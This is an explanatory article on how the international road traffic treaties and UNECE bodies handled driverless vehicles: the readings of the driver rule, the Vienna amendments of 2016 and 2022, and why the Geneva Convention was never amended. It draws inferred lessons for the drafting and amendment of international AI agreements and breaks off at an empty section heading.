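# What amending road traffic treaties for automated driving teaches about international AI agreements

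## Which treaties and bodies govern vehicles that drive themselves?

Four international treaties set the main rules for road vehicles that cross borders, including vehicles that drive themselves. Two govern how people must behave on the road and which foreign vehicles and drivers a country admits. The other two govern how makers must build vehicles and who certifies them. Committees of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), in Geneva, oversee all four. The treaties date from 1949 to 1998, so their drafters were writing for vehicles with a person at the wheel.

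On 25 September 2025, an electric truck made by the Swedish company Einride crossed the border between Norway and Sweden at the Ørje customs station with no human driver. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF called it the first such crossing in *A truck drives across the border*. The truck has no cab or passenger compartment, according to Heise's *Freight transport*. Because Sweden is in the European Union and Norway is not, the load also had to clear customs, which the driver normally handles. The Norwegian customs agency helped arrange the crossing, according to FreightWaves' *Einride completes world's first cabless autonomous border crossing*.

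A crossing like this raises the legal questions of whether the country on the other side allows driverless vehicles on its roads and whether it accepts the standard to which the maker built the vehicle. A truck with approved brakes, lights and sensors still cannot run without a driver where traffic law requires one, and a country that allows driverless traffic may refuse a truck that no recognised authority has approved.

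Norway and Sweden are an easy pair, because both have joined all four treaties. Between Canada and the United States only two would apply.

### The two traffic conventions

The 1949 Convention on Road Traffic, or Geneva Convention, gives countries a common basis for their traffic laws and a framework for admitting each other's vehicles and drivers, including recognition of international driving permits. It is unrelated to the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war. The convention had 103 parties in August 2026, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1949) status list. The United States ratified it in 1950 and the United Kingdom in 1957, and Japan joined in 1964. China applies it only in Hong Kong and Macao. The European Union is not a party, though most of its member states are.

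The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, or Vienna Convention, covers the same subjects as the Geneva Convention in much more detail. The American law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes in *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020) that by the 1960s the procedure for amending the Geneva Convention had come to look like an obstacle to uniform rules, and the UN's Economic and Social Council called a conference to write a replacement. The Vienna Convention came into force in 1977 and had 91 parties in April 2026, according to the United Nations' status list for the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968). But it never fully replaced the older treaty. The United States, Japan and the People's Republic of China did not join, and the United Kingdom, which signed on the first day, did not ratify until 2018.

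So the two conventions operate in parallel. In 2020 Smith counted 133 states bound by at least one: 52 by the Geneva Convention only, 34 by the Vienna Convention only, and 47 by both. Both treaties have gained members since. Membership varies even within the European Union. Germany has joined only the Vienna Convention, Spain and Ireland only the Geneva Convention, and France both.

Governments disagree about whether a state that has joined both conventions is still bound by the Geneva Convention. Some hold that ratifying the Vienna Convention frees it entirely. Others hold that it still has Geneva obligations to any state that has joined only the Geneva Convention, as France would to the United States. Smith thinks the disagreement matters only because governments widely regard the Geneva Convention as impossible to amend in practice, and because both texts contain nearly the same sentence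 requiring every vehicle to have a driver.

### The two agreements on construction

Under the 1958 Agreement, governments write UN Regulations, technical rules for vehicles and parts such as brakes, tyres and lamps. A contracting party (a state or regional organisation bound by the treaty) picks the Regulations it wants to apply. It must then accept approvals other parties have issued under those Regulations. UNECE's guide to the system, *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), counted 149 UN Regulations.

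Parties can choose which Regulations to accept. According to the treaty records of the United Nations (1958), Japan accepted five when it joined in 1998, while Andorra accepted eight and Viet Nam none when they joined in 2023. The number of parties is therefore a poor guide to how many countries apply any given rule. The same records listed 60 parties in March 2026, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, China or Canada. By June there were 62, according to the Agence France-Presse report in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One of the two newcomers was Cambodia, whose membership was due to take effect in April according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026).

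The 1998 Agreement suits countries that want common technical rules but will not, or cannot yet, accept approvals from abroad. Japan, the United States and the European Community led the negotiations, and the United States was the first to sign. The agreement produces Global Technical Regulations. According to UNECE's guide, a party that votes for one must start its domestic procedure for adopting it, but may still decide against it at the end. The agreement had 40 parties in May 2026, according to the United Nations' status list for the *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998).

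| | Geneva Convention (1949) | Vienna Convention (1968) | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Traffic | Traffic | Construction | Construction |
| Parties in 2026 | 103 (August) | 91 (April) | 62 (June) | 40 (May) |
| United States | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| China | Hong Kong and Macao only | No | No | Yes |
| European Union | No; member states join singly | No; member states join singly | Yes | Yes |
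| Japan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the 1998 Agreement has all five, and it is the looser of the two agreements on construction. The gaps matter because neither China nor the United States, where many of these vehicles operate, has joined the Vienna Convention or the 1958 Agreement. Their combined fleets of robotaxis (driverless taxis) more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures that CTV News cites. Because of these gaps, governments adopting rules for automated driving in June 2026 voted on the same text twice in one day, once under each construction agreement.

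### WP.1, WP.29 and GRVA

UNECE divides responsibility for these treaties between two bodies, both under its Inland Transport Committee. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, known as WP.1 (for "working party"), is responsible for the two traffic conventions. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, WP.29, is responsible for the two construction agreements and a smaller 1997 agreement on the periodic inspection of vehicles already in use. A government that wants driverless vehicles on its roads may need an answer from both bodies, and its delegates to each may come from different ministries.

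WP.29 meets three times a year and leaves the drafting to six working parties of experts. One of these, GRVA, handles automated and connected vehicles and was formed in 2018 out of an older group on brakes and running gear. The rules of June 2026 took the usual route. An informal group co-chaired by Japan prepared the text. Session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, record that GRVA adopted the drafts and that in March the Japanese co-chair told WP.29 some provisions were still in square brackets, which mark unsettled wording. The final votes followed on 24 June, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) noted that the rules came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true.

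Any member of the United Nations may take part in the meetings, as may regional organisations such as the European Union, whose member states agree on a common position before each session through a decision of the Council of the EU. Sessions of WP.29 are public. A non-governmental organisation can take part as an adviser if it has consultative status with the Economic and Social Council, or if WP.29's steering committee agrees. According to UNECE's guide, between six and fifteen such organisations usually attend, and some pay for tests or draft proposals for new rules. The list of participants on GlobalAutoRegs includes the carmaker Audi, the safety-equipment supplier Autoliv and the standards body ASTM International. The carmakers' association, OICA, speaks in the debates.

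None of these can vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Vehicle Regulations* points out that only contracting parties can, in a separate committee for each agreement. Industry therefore has a great deal of influence over a draft but no formal say in its adoption.

The United Nations set up UNECE, the European commission that hosts these treaties and bodies, in 1947 to help rebuild Europe after the war. During the Cold War it was one of the few places where East and West could do economic business. Its 56 member states are in Europe, Central Asia and North America, and do not include Japan or China.

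Governments negotiated both traffic conventions at United Nations conferences, so the conventions were never regional, although UNECE administers them. The 1958 Agreement began as a European arrangement, and a 1995 revision opened it to countries outside the region, according to Wikiwand's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*. Japan joined in 1998, Australia in 2000, South Africa in 2001 and South Korea in 2004. In March 2000 the old working party took the name World Forum. UNECE (2000) traced the change to earlier work on harmonising requirements within Europe.

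Trade probably explains most of this growth, although this is an inference from how the agreement works. A car-exporting country gains more by joining a system whose approvals its customers already accept than by starting a rival one. The technical expertise was also in Geneva, which probably gave countries another reason to join.

### How a vehicle gets its approval

Countries have two ways of making sure that a vehicle meets the rules before it reaches the road.

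Type approval means a government authority certifies a model before anyone sells it. Suppose a company designs a new headlamp and takes it to the Dutch authority, which has it tested against the UN Regulation for headlamps. If the lamp passes, the authority issues an approval, and every lamp of that type carries the letter E and the number 4, which stands for the Netherlands (Germany is 1, Japan 43). The authority must also make sure the factory keeps building the lamp as approved.

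Under self-certification, the system used in the United States, the manufacturer declares that a new car meets the federal safety standards and can then sell it without prior government approval. The regulator can test cars afterwards and order a recall if they fall short.

Mutual recognition makes type approval valuable abroad. Japan must accept the Dutch-approved headlamp without a new test if it applies the same Regulation, but has no such duty otherwise. Likewise, the duty to accept approvals of driverless cars binds only those parties that apply the new Regulation. CTV News overstated this duty when it reported that a car produced in one country of the 1958 Agreement can now be sold in the others "without further controls". Until 2018, mutual recognition covered parts and systems but not complete vehicles.

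The duty to accept foreign approvals is more likely to keep the United States out of the 1958 Agreement than self-certification is, since the 1998 Agreement differs mainly in lacking that duty. Self-certification does not by itself prevent membership, because the 1958 Agreement expressly accepts it as an alternative to type approval, and South Korea, which uses it, is a member.

Approval can also come with limits. By September 2026, the Chinese company Pony.ai and its partner Verne were carrying passengers in Zagreb in cars with no driver. However, EU-wide approval for such cars is capped at 1,500 a year, according to Popa (2026) in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*. Approval also covers only how the car is built. Each country's traffic law determines whether it may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

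### Assistance, handover and driverless operation

Engineers commonly grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale published by the standards body SAE International, but three groups are enough for legal purposes.

In driver assistance (up to level 2), the car may steer, brake and keep its distance, but a human constantly watches the road and remains the driver. At level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The human may attend to something else but must take over when the system signals. Driverless systems (levels 4 and 5) need no human to take over, so the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A level 4 vehicle can drive without a human only in certain places or conditions, such as within one city for a robotaxi, while a level 5 vehicle could do so anywhere.

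The term "automated driving system" covers level 3 and above, where hardware and software together carry out all the real-time tasks of driving. The June 2026 rules likewise exclude assistance systems. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a manufacturer to show that its system can safely perform the entire driving task.

### Four points of comparison with AI

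Smith asked in 2020 what should happen when a promising new technology conflicts with an entrenched treaty. Governments now face a similar question over advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them), but no treaty yet covers most of it. Published comparisons between AI and other treaty regimes seldom use road vehicles, so many of the lessons here are inferences.

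Automated vehicles came onto WP.1's agenda around 2001, and global technical rules for them followed in 2026. Governments worked through an existing regional commission and two overlapping agreements instead of founding a new body. They put detailed rules in technical annexes, which they can revise without reopening a treaty's main text. The vehicle treaties leave enforcement almost entirely to national authorities.

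## Did the treaties forbid a vehicle without a human driver?

Governments never agreed on an answer. By 2020 they were defending three different readings of the driver rule that the two traffic conventions share.

### The wording of the driver rule

Under Article 8 of the Geneva Convention, every vehicle "shall have a driver", and drivers must "at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". Under the nearly identical Article 8 of the Vienna Convention, every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles "shall have a driver", who must "at all times be able to control his vehicle".

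Article 13 of the Vienna Convention goes further, requiring that a driver "in all circumstances have his vehicle under control" and be "at all times in a position to perform all manoeuvres required of him". The closest rule in the Geneva Convention, Article 10, requires only that drivers keep their speed under control and drive in "a reasonable and prudent manner".

The definitions of a driver also differ. In the United Nations text of the Geneva Convention, a driver is any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals on a road, "or who is in actual physical control of the same". The French version uses "maîtrise effective" (effective control), without the word "physical". The Vienna definition does not mention control, but the United Nations text of that convention requires every driver to be physically and mentally fit to drive, and the driver of a motor vehicle to have the necessary knowledge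 and skill.

According to Electronic Design's *Ticketing Autonomous Vehicles*, Bryant Walker Smith concluded that the drafters of the Geneva Convention wrote the control rule with animals in mind, perhaps with carts in tow. Nobody in 1949 was choosing between a human driver and a computer, and Smith wrote that a deliberate rule requiring a car to have a driver would have seemed about as important then as one requiring it to stay in contact with the ground.

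### Three readings of the rule

In his 2020 essay, Smith distinguishes three interpretations that governments put forward in WP.1. The standard method in international law for testing them is to start from the ordinary meaning of the words in context, read those words in light of the treaty's purpose, and take account of later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning. The arguments from text and purpose below are mostly inferences from the conventions themselves.

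On the strict reading, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so a car whose occupant can take the wheel may comply, but an empty robotaxi cannot. Much of the text supports this reading. It defines a driver as a "person" and requires the driver to be fit, skilled and, under Article 13, ready for every manoeuvre. But Article 8 requires only that the driver be able to control the vehicle, not that they actually control it, and it doesn't require the driver to be inside.

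According to their preambles, both conventions are meant to make international traffic safer and easier through uniform rules. The strict reading, that every vehicle must have a human driver, keeps the rules uniform, but it helps safety only while humans drive better than machines. Governments that held this reading still did not stop automated driving at home. Smith reports that they justified this by pointing to an amendment they thought was imminent, or by arguing that the conventions exempted certain limited activities.

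On the broad reading, a human who controls the vehicle strategically, by choosing a destination or telling it to stop, is also a driver, so every automated vehicle can have one. The Geneva definition gives this reading some support. It lists a person who drives separately from a person in actual physical control, which suggests that someone might drive without physical control, much as a herder guides animals without controlling each step they take.

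But a taxi passenger also chooses the destination and can ask to stop, and nobody calls the passenger the driver. Article 13 seems to require a driver to be able to brake for a child, which someone who has only typed in an address cannot do. If the passenger had to count as the driver under the Vienna Convention, the fitness rule would also prevent many people who are unable to drive from travelling alone. UN News' *UN resolution paves way for mass use of driverless cars* (2018) reported UNECE's view that automated vehicles could improve these people's lives.

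The remaining reading is that the driver requirements do not apply to automated driving because the conventions' drafters did not consider it. The history supports this reading, and Article 5 of the Geneva Convention leaves matters "not provided for" to domestic law. However, the words "every vehicle" are general, and the drafters wrote exceptions where they wanted them. For example, the Geneva rule on splitting up long convoys has an exception for regions where nomads migrate.

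The treaty's rules on speed, overtaking and giving way mostly bind drivers. Under the gap reading, it is also unclear who owes those duties if an automated vehicle has no driver. Each country could fill the gap with its own law, but the rules would then be somewhat less uniform.

The strict reading probably fits the treaties' wording best, particularly that of the Vienna Convention. The other two readings fit the treaties' safety purpose better if the vehicles are in fact safe. State practice did not settle the question, because some governments allowed automated driving believing it was already lawful, while others allowed it and sought an amendment. Smith thinks that if automated driving becomes prevalent, this could eventually be a strong argument that it is lawful.

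### Which governments preferred which reading

The strict reading was more likely to appeal to a civil law country that had ratified the Vienna Convention, copied its provisions into national traffic law and wanted deeper international integration. The two permissive readings were more likely to appeal to a common law country that had joined the Geneva Convention, had not copied its provisions into national law and preferred looser cooperation. Smith adds that there were exceptions.

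Part of the reason is probably practical. Where a national traffic code contains the driver rule, police and courts apply its words directly, so officials want the words changed. A government without such a code can more easily adopt a new interpretation.

It also mattered that only the Vienna Convention could in practice be amended. Smith observes that when a solution looks procedurally workable, governments become interested in the interpretation that makes it legally appropriate. A country in the Geneva Convention that accepted the strict reading would have had a problem it could not realistically fix.

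The early proposals fit this pattern. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2014 proposal from Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy to amend the Vienna Convention so that drivers could use systems that control a vehicle's behaviour for them, because using such systems could be seen as conflicting with the driver's duty of control. In 2022, the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law (ISDC) still described the convention's approach to automated driving as "restrictive" and expected the amendment then under way to replace it with more liberal rules.

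### The position in the United States

The United States has joined only the Geneva Convention, and driverless taxis operate there without any amendment to it. In the early 2010s, newspapers and Wikipedia described such vehicles as illegal on most or all American roads. But in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, Smith (2013) reviewed international, federal and state law and found nothing that categorically prohibited automated driving. Nevada, Florida and California, which the press said had "legalized" these vehicles, had therefore mainly regulated them.

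*Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2014) starts from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited. Smith considered the Geneva Convention one of the stronger challenges to the legality of automated vehicles, because a ratified treaty can have the force of federal law and no state can repeal it. The paper concludes that the convention probably does not prohibit automated driving, because a vehicle likely meets the control requirement if a human can intervene.

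In his 2013 article, Smith argued that even a vehicle with nobody at the wheel would probably comply if it performed at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human driver would. It would then be under control, whether its legal driver was a human, a computer or a company.

These two tests can give different results for an empty taxi. It passes the performance test if it drives well, but it passes the intervention test only if somebody, perhaps at a remote desk, can step in. The performance test is also further from the convention's wording, because it defines control by how the vehicle behaves, while the convention refers to what a driver is able to do. The convention defines a driver as a person, a term that lawyers often apply to companies but that is much harder to apply to a computer.

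Nevada considered more than one definition of the driver while writing its own rules. *Backseat Driving* (Smith, 2012) reports that an early draft gave the technology itself the rights and duties of a driver. A later draft deemed the driver to be the person who engages the system, whether or not that person is in the vehicle. The later version is close to the broad reading of the treaties. Smith questioned whether officials could lawfully name someone as the driver of a car that, under the state's own statute, drives itself.

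In an American court, a plaintiff might argue that the treaty overrides a state law permitting automated driving, or an injured person might use the treaty to support a claim for damages. But Smith noted that a plaintiff would have to show a particular harm, and that courts give only some treaties automatic effect as domestic law. At least two Supreme Court justices appeared to believe that this treaty had that effect.

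State law has probably caused more difficulty in practice than the treaty. Hubbard and Starger (2025) found in *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles* that most states had done nothing on their own to prepare, while a minority had passed inconsistent reforms. Smith predicted in 2013 that the technology was much more likely to shape the interpretation of the treaty than to be shaped by it, and he has been right so far about the United States.

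That does not make the American reading binding on other countries. Their governments had little reason to challenge it, since robotaxis in San Francisco do not drive into their territory. Their silence therefore may not mean that they agree.

### The 2018 resolution

Smith found that governments in WP.1 sought a common position for two different reasons. Some feared that the unresolved driver rule would delay automated vehicles. Others feared that companies would deploy the vehicles anyway and so undermine international law.

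Which worry is more pressing depends on the country. A carmaker has reason to fear the treaty if its government reads it strictly. Where driverless services already run under a disputed interpretation, the greater danger is that governments start treating the driver rule, and perhaps other rules, as optional.

WP.1 tried to find common ground without amending either convention. In March 2017 it was considering a draft "common understanding" of how the two conventions applied to automated driving functions. By January 2018 a draft resolution had replaced it, and WP.1 adopted the final version by consensus that September. UNECE's *Resolution on the deployment of highly and fully automated vehicles* (2018) offers parties to both conventions guidance on bringing these vehicles, which correspond roughly to levels 4 and 5, into their domestic law.

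Most of the resolution's recommendations concern how the vehicles should behave. An automated driving system should obey traffic rules, interact safely with surrounding traffic and minimise danger in unforeseen situations. According to UN News, it should also tolerate users' errors, communicate clearly with people inside and outside the vehicle, and let them deactivate it safely. Other recommendations are for users and governments, including that governments work with industry and civil society.

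CLEPA's *UNECE adopted resolution on the deployment of automated vehicles in road traffic*, an account from the association of European car-parts suppliers, describes the resolution as a non-binding guide. A government that ignores it therefore breaks no treaty obligation.

Governments disagreed about what the resolution meant. Those that already considered automated driving lawful took its adoption as strong evidence that their interpretation was reasonable, because WP.1 was unlikely to advise on deploying vehicles that the conventions forbade. Opponents of that interpretation denied that the resolution endorsed it. They saw the resolution as a first step towards amending the Vienna Convention, with recommendations that could apply alongside the existing driver rule in the meantime.

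Both groups could vote for the text because they agreed on how an automated vehicle should behave, even though they disagreed about who was driving it. That disagreement resurfaced almost immediately. UNECE's page for the *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2018) records that in November WP.1's secretary told WP.29 that the Vienna Convention needed further amendments for highly automated vehicles.

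In 2020, eight governments, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed what became Article 34bis, which treats the driver requirement as met under certain conditions. They said they wanted greater "legal certainty" (UNECE, *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic*, 2020), which the resolution had evidently not given them. In May 2023, another group was still working on a separate legal instrument for automated vehicles (United Nations, *Group of Experts on drafting a new legal instrument*, 2023).

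### Hidden assumptions in an AI agreement

The lessons for AI here are inferences, and one case is limited evidence. Still, the driver rule became an unintended obstacle because its drafters assumed the technology of their time when they wrote a general duty.

An AI agreement could do the same. A rule that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power assumes that danger comes from large training runs, and it would miss a dangerous system built with less. A rule that requires a human to approve every important action by an AI agent assumes that people can keep up with the agent. If they cannot, governments may end up arguing about what counts as approval.

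Drafters can state the purpose of each rule, even if they can't list assumptions they don't notice. Governments reading Article 8 had to guess whether its purpose was to ensure human judgement, to have a person to hold responsible, or simply to keep the vehicle under control, and each answer leads to a different view of an empty robotaxi.

Reinterpreting a treaty is faster than amending it. The United States needed no vote in Geneva, and WP.1 went from a draft resolution to an adopted one in about nine months. But reinterpretation left disagreement about what the treaties required, which governments could tolerate because each controls its own roads. Such disagreement would be harder to tolerate in an AI agreement under which countries limit their own development on condition that others do the same. If two governments read the limit differently, one may believe the other is cheating when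 the other believes it is complying.

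## How was the Vienna Convention amended, and why was the Geneva Convention not?

Most governments never reply when the United Nations sends them a proposed amendment to one of the road traffic conventions. Under the Vienna Convention, their silence counts as acceptance, and the parties used that rule to amend the provisions on drivers in 2016 and 2022. Under the Geneva Convention, silence has the same result as a refusal, and no amendment to that treaty has ever taken effect.

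### Amending the Vienna Convention

Article 49 of the Vienna Convention sets out the amendment procedure, and its full text appears in the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021). Any party may propose an amendment by sending the text and an explanatory memorandum to the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary (the official who keeps the text and passes notices between the parties). The Secretary-General circulates the proposal, and the parties have twelve months to accept it, reject it or ask for a conference.

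An amendment counts as accepted if fewer than a third of the parties reject it or ask for a conference. There are now 91 parties, so it takes 31 objections to block an amendment. A request for a conference counts as an objection, even if the government making it supports the proposal. An accepted amendment takes effect six months later for every party except those that objected in time, and they can still accept it afterwards.

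A proposal that draws 31 objections can still go to a conference. The Secretary-General must call one if fewer than half of the parties (at most 45) reject the proposal outright and at least a third (again 31) accept it or ask for a conference. Silence no longer counts in the proposal's favour at this stage, so a proposal with 31 rejections and only a few written acceptances would be rejected. A conference can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority, and the parties then have another twelve months to opt out.

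Governments have used the opt-out selectively. A large package of amendments from Poland took effect in September 1993, and Denmark, Germany, Norway and Sweden accepted most of it. According to United Nations treaty records, however, the three Nordic countries had rejected its rule on giving way to traffic already on a motorway. Norway preferred the "zip-fastener" principle, under which merging cars take turns. Germany reserved the right to have no speed limit on some roads.

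Article 49 lets a single government propose an amendment without going through WP.1. In practice, governments negotiate the text there first, so those likely to object have usually given their views before the notice goes out. That makes it easier to treat silence as consent, but a country can still take on a new treaty obligation without anyone there deciding to. Some governments prefer to make an explicit decision. The United Kingdom presented the 2022 amendment to Parliament in October 2021, with the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1*, and sent a formal acceptance three days before the deadline, although silence would have had the same effect.

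### Amending the Geneva Convention

Under Article 31 of the Geneva Convention, which the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendments to Paragraph 1 of Annex 3* (2015) quotes in full, the amendment process also begins with a proposal from any party and a notice from the Secretary-General. In the notice, the Secretary-General asks each party to say within four months whether it favours acceptance, favours rejection or wants a conference.

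If two-thirds of the parties write that they favour acceptance, the Secretary-General notifies all of them, and the amendment takes effect ninety days later for all but those that object. If a quarter ask for a conference, the Secretary-General must call one. The conference can adopt the amendment by a two-thirds vote, but two-thirds of all the parties must then accept it.

The Geneva Convention has 103 parties, and by either route two-thirds of them, or 69 governments, must accept an amendment. Twenty-six can force a conference on a change to the main text. Thirty-five can block an amendment by doing nothing, even if the other 68 want it.

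The proposals in the United Nations records for the two conventions show the difference.

| Circulated | Convention | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Geneva | Proposal from Austria | Did not take effect |
| March 1964 | Geneva | Proposal from France | Did not take effect |
| March 1992 | Vienna | Polish package | In force September 1993 |
| September 2004 | Vienna | Russian package | In force March 2006 |
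| September 2014 | Vienna | Driver's control (Articles 8 and 39) | In force March 2016 |
| March 2015 | Vienna | Registration numbers (Annex 2) | Accepted April 2016 |
| November 2015 | Geneva | Driver's control (Articles 8 and 22) | No acceptance |
| November 2015 | Geneva | Registration numbers (Annex 3) | No acceptance |
| January 2021 | Vienna | Automated driving (Article 34bis) | In force July 2022 |
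| August 2023 | Vienna | Articles 25bis and 32, Annexes 1 and 5 | Accepted August 2024 |

The proposal to amend the Vienna Convention's rules on registration numbers succeeded, but Belgium's proposal to amend the Geneva Convention's rules did not, even though few people feel strongly about the format of a number plate. Controversy over automated driving is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the Geneva Convention has stayed the same.

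Few governments accepted even the successful amendments in writing. The United Nations lists written acceptances of the 2014 proposal from two of the 73 parties at the time, Finland and Switzerland. For Article 34bis, it lists acceptances from four of about 85 parties, Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. It lists no rejections of either amendment. Under a two-thirds rule like the Geneva Convention's, the 2014 proposal would have needed 49 acceptances and Article 34bis about 57.

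The drafters of an AI agreement would also have to decide whether a government that doesn't respond to a proposed amendment has accepted it. If they expect to amend the agreement often, this record supports the Vienna rule, which counts silence as acceptance. Letting governments opt out of amendments would need more thought, although this is an inference from how the treaties work. A different merging rule in Norway doesn't harm drivers in Poland. But if a country that leads in AI development could refuse a tighter limit and stay in the agreement under the old one, other countries might refuse it too.

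Article 31 of the Geneva Convention has a possible remedy that Article 49 of the Vienna Convention lacks. A conference can decide by a two-thirds vote that a party will lose its membership if it declares that it does not accept a particular amendment and still has not accepted it twelve months after the amendment takes effect. Governments have never used this power, because no amendment has got that far. It would put pressure only on a country that valued its membership.

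### Article 8(5bis) and driver assistance

The 2016 amendment concerned cars that still had a driver. People had begun to ask whether modern assistance systems were compatible with the driver's duty of control, because a car that brakes or steers by itself might, on a strict view, be taking control away from its driver. The carmakers' association OICA raised this problem in a 2013 proposal, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). WP.29 wanted the convention to match its own vehicle regulations, because otherwise a government could approve a system under one treaty while another treaty arguably prohibited drivers from using it.

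WP.1 approved a text in March 2014, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the 68th session of the Working Party* (2014), and the Secretary-General circulated it that September. The Dutch government's treaty series prints the English wording in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016). The new paragraph, Article 8(5bis), covers "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven". It gives them two ways to be compatible with the driver's duties of control in Articles 8(5) and 13(1):

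- The system meets the conditions for construction, fitting and use in international vehicle rules. A footnote identifies these as the UN Regulations under the 1958 Agreement and the Global Technical Regulations under the 1998 Agreement.
- The system does not meet those conditions, but the driver can override it or switch it off.

A steering aid that complies with a UN Regulation therefore qualifies even if the driver cannot turn it off. A system not yet covered by any Regulation qualifies if it has an off switch. The same amendment added a sentence to Article 39 so that vehicles whose systems meet the international rules also count as meeting the convention's own technical conditions in Annex 5.

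This is a deeming clause, which treats a requirement as met when stated conditions hold. The driver's duty of control remains in the convention, with its wording unchanged.

Article 8(5bis) did not allow driverless vehicles, because it applies only to the duties of control. Article 8(1) still required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and the off-switch route also needs a driver to use the switch. In July 2015, eight months before the amendment took effect, Belgium and Sweden proposed changing Article 8 again because of advances in automated driving, according to the list of papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *United Nations Agreement*.

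### The parallel proposal for the Geneva Convention

Many countries belong to both conventions, so changing only one would have left them with two different rules on control. By December 2014, WP.1 also had a paper on amending Articles 8 and 22 of the Geneva Convention (GlobalAutoRegs, *Amendments to Article 8 and Article 22*, 2014). Article 8 contains the driver rule and Article 22 covers the condition and equipment of vehicles, so they roughly match the articles that the Vienna amendment changed.

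Austria, Belgium, France and Italy sponsored the proposal to amend the Geneva Convention. Germany, the fifth sponsor of the Vienna amendment, could not sponsor this one because it has never joined the Geneva Convention. The Secretary-General circulated the proposal on 3 November 2015, as the United Nations' *Proposition d'amendement aux articles 8 et 22* (2015) records.

Going by when countries joined, the Geneva Convention had 96 parties at the time, so the sponsors needed 64 acceptances. The four-month reply period ended on 3 March 2016. The United Nations list shows a second notice about the proposal on 22 March but no later notice of acceptance. In 2020, Smith confirmed that the parties to the convention had never adopted an amendment to it.

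The proposal to amend the Geneva Convention seems to have ended without a formal decision. Article 49 of the Vienna Convention defines when an unsuccessful amendment counts as rejected, but Article 31 of the Geneva Convention has no such provision. Most likely too few governments replied, since hardly any replied to the Vienna proposal either.

Nobody appears to have tried again to amend the Geneva Convention when WP.1 turned to driverless vehicles. In 2021 the British Department for Transport wrote that the convention's parties had not pressed for changes and that, in its view, both conventions were already flexible enough for automated vehicles to operate safely.

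A government that allows driverless taxis under a permissive reading of the Geneva Convention also gains little by proposing to amend it, and it takes a legal risk. The proposal would imply that the existing text is a problem, and if it failed, as every earlier one had, opponents of the permissive reading could cite the failure. This is an inference, but Smith describes a closely related worry that shaped the next Vienna amendment.

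### Article 34bis and driverless vehicles

An informal group of experts under WP.1 had a compromise text for driverless vehicles by December 2019. WP.1 adopted it unchanged in September 2020. The Secretary-General circulated it on 14 January 2021, and it took effect on 14 July 2022.

UNECE's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2020) sets out two definitions that the amendment adds to the Vienna Convention. An automated driving system is a vehicle system that uses hardware and software to exercise "dynamic control" on a sustained basis. Dynamic control means performing "all the real-time operational and tactical functions" needed to move the vehicle. These include steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to events in traffic, and planning and signalling manoeuvres.

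The word "all" excludes a system that steers while a human watches the road. "Sustained" presumably excludes an emergency brake that acts for a second or two. The definition doesn't mention choosing the destination, so it leaves open whether a passenger who does that is in some sense driving.

Article 34bis itself then says that the requirement for every moving vehicle to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle is using such a system, provided that the system complies with two sets of rules:

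- **Condition (a), on the vehicle.** The system must comply with domestic technical regulations and with any applicable international legal instrument on vehicles and their parts. According to the memorandum that seven governments attached to the text, "domestic" refers to the country where the system is in use. An international instrument is one that this country has accepted, which may include the 1958 and 1998 Agreements. The condition works with both type approval and self-certification.
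- **Condition (b), on its use.** The system must comply with domestic legislation governing operation. A government can use this condition to add requirements of its own.

The last sentence of the article limits its effect to the territory of the party whose rules apply. The memorandum explains that a country does not have to accept automated driving, or act to prevent it, merely because another country allows it.

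Norway and Sweden are both parties to the Vienna Convention, but when a cabless Einride truck crossed from Norway into Sweden in 2025, it had to comply with Norway's rules before the border and Sweden's after it. If Sweden had had no rules allowing such a truck, Article 34bis would have had no effect there, and the ordinary requirement to have a driver would have applied regardless of Norway's permission. The amendment therefore lets each country authorise driverless vehicles on its own territory but does not give anyone a right to drive them across a border.

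Article 34bis is also narrow because it treats only the requirement to have a driver as met. The convention's many other rules for drivers, such as those on control, speed and giving way, still apply, and the article does not specify who must follow them when the driver's seat is empty. The Department for Transport reads the article as leaving each country to ensure, in its own law, that somebody or something fulfils a driver's usual duties.

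The conditions also have to hold the whole time the vehicle is moving. If an empty taxi's system shut down while the car was still rolling, the taxi would, on a literal reading, break the driver rule. Governments therefore have a reason to require that a system bring the vehicle to a safe stop before it disengages.

### Why both sides could accept the text

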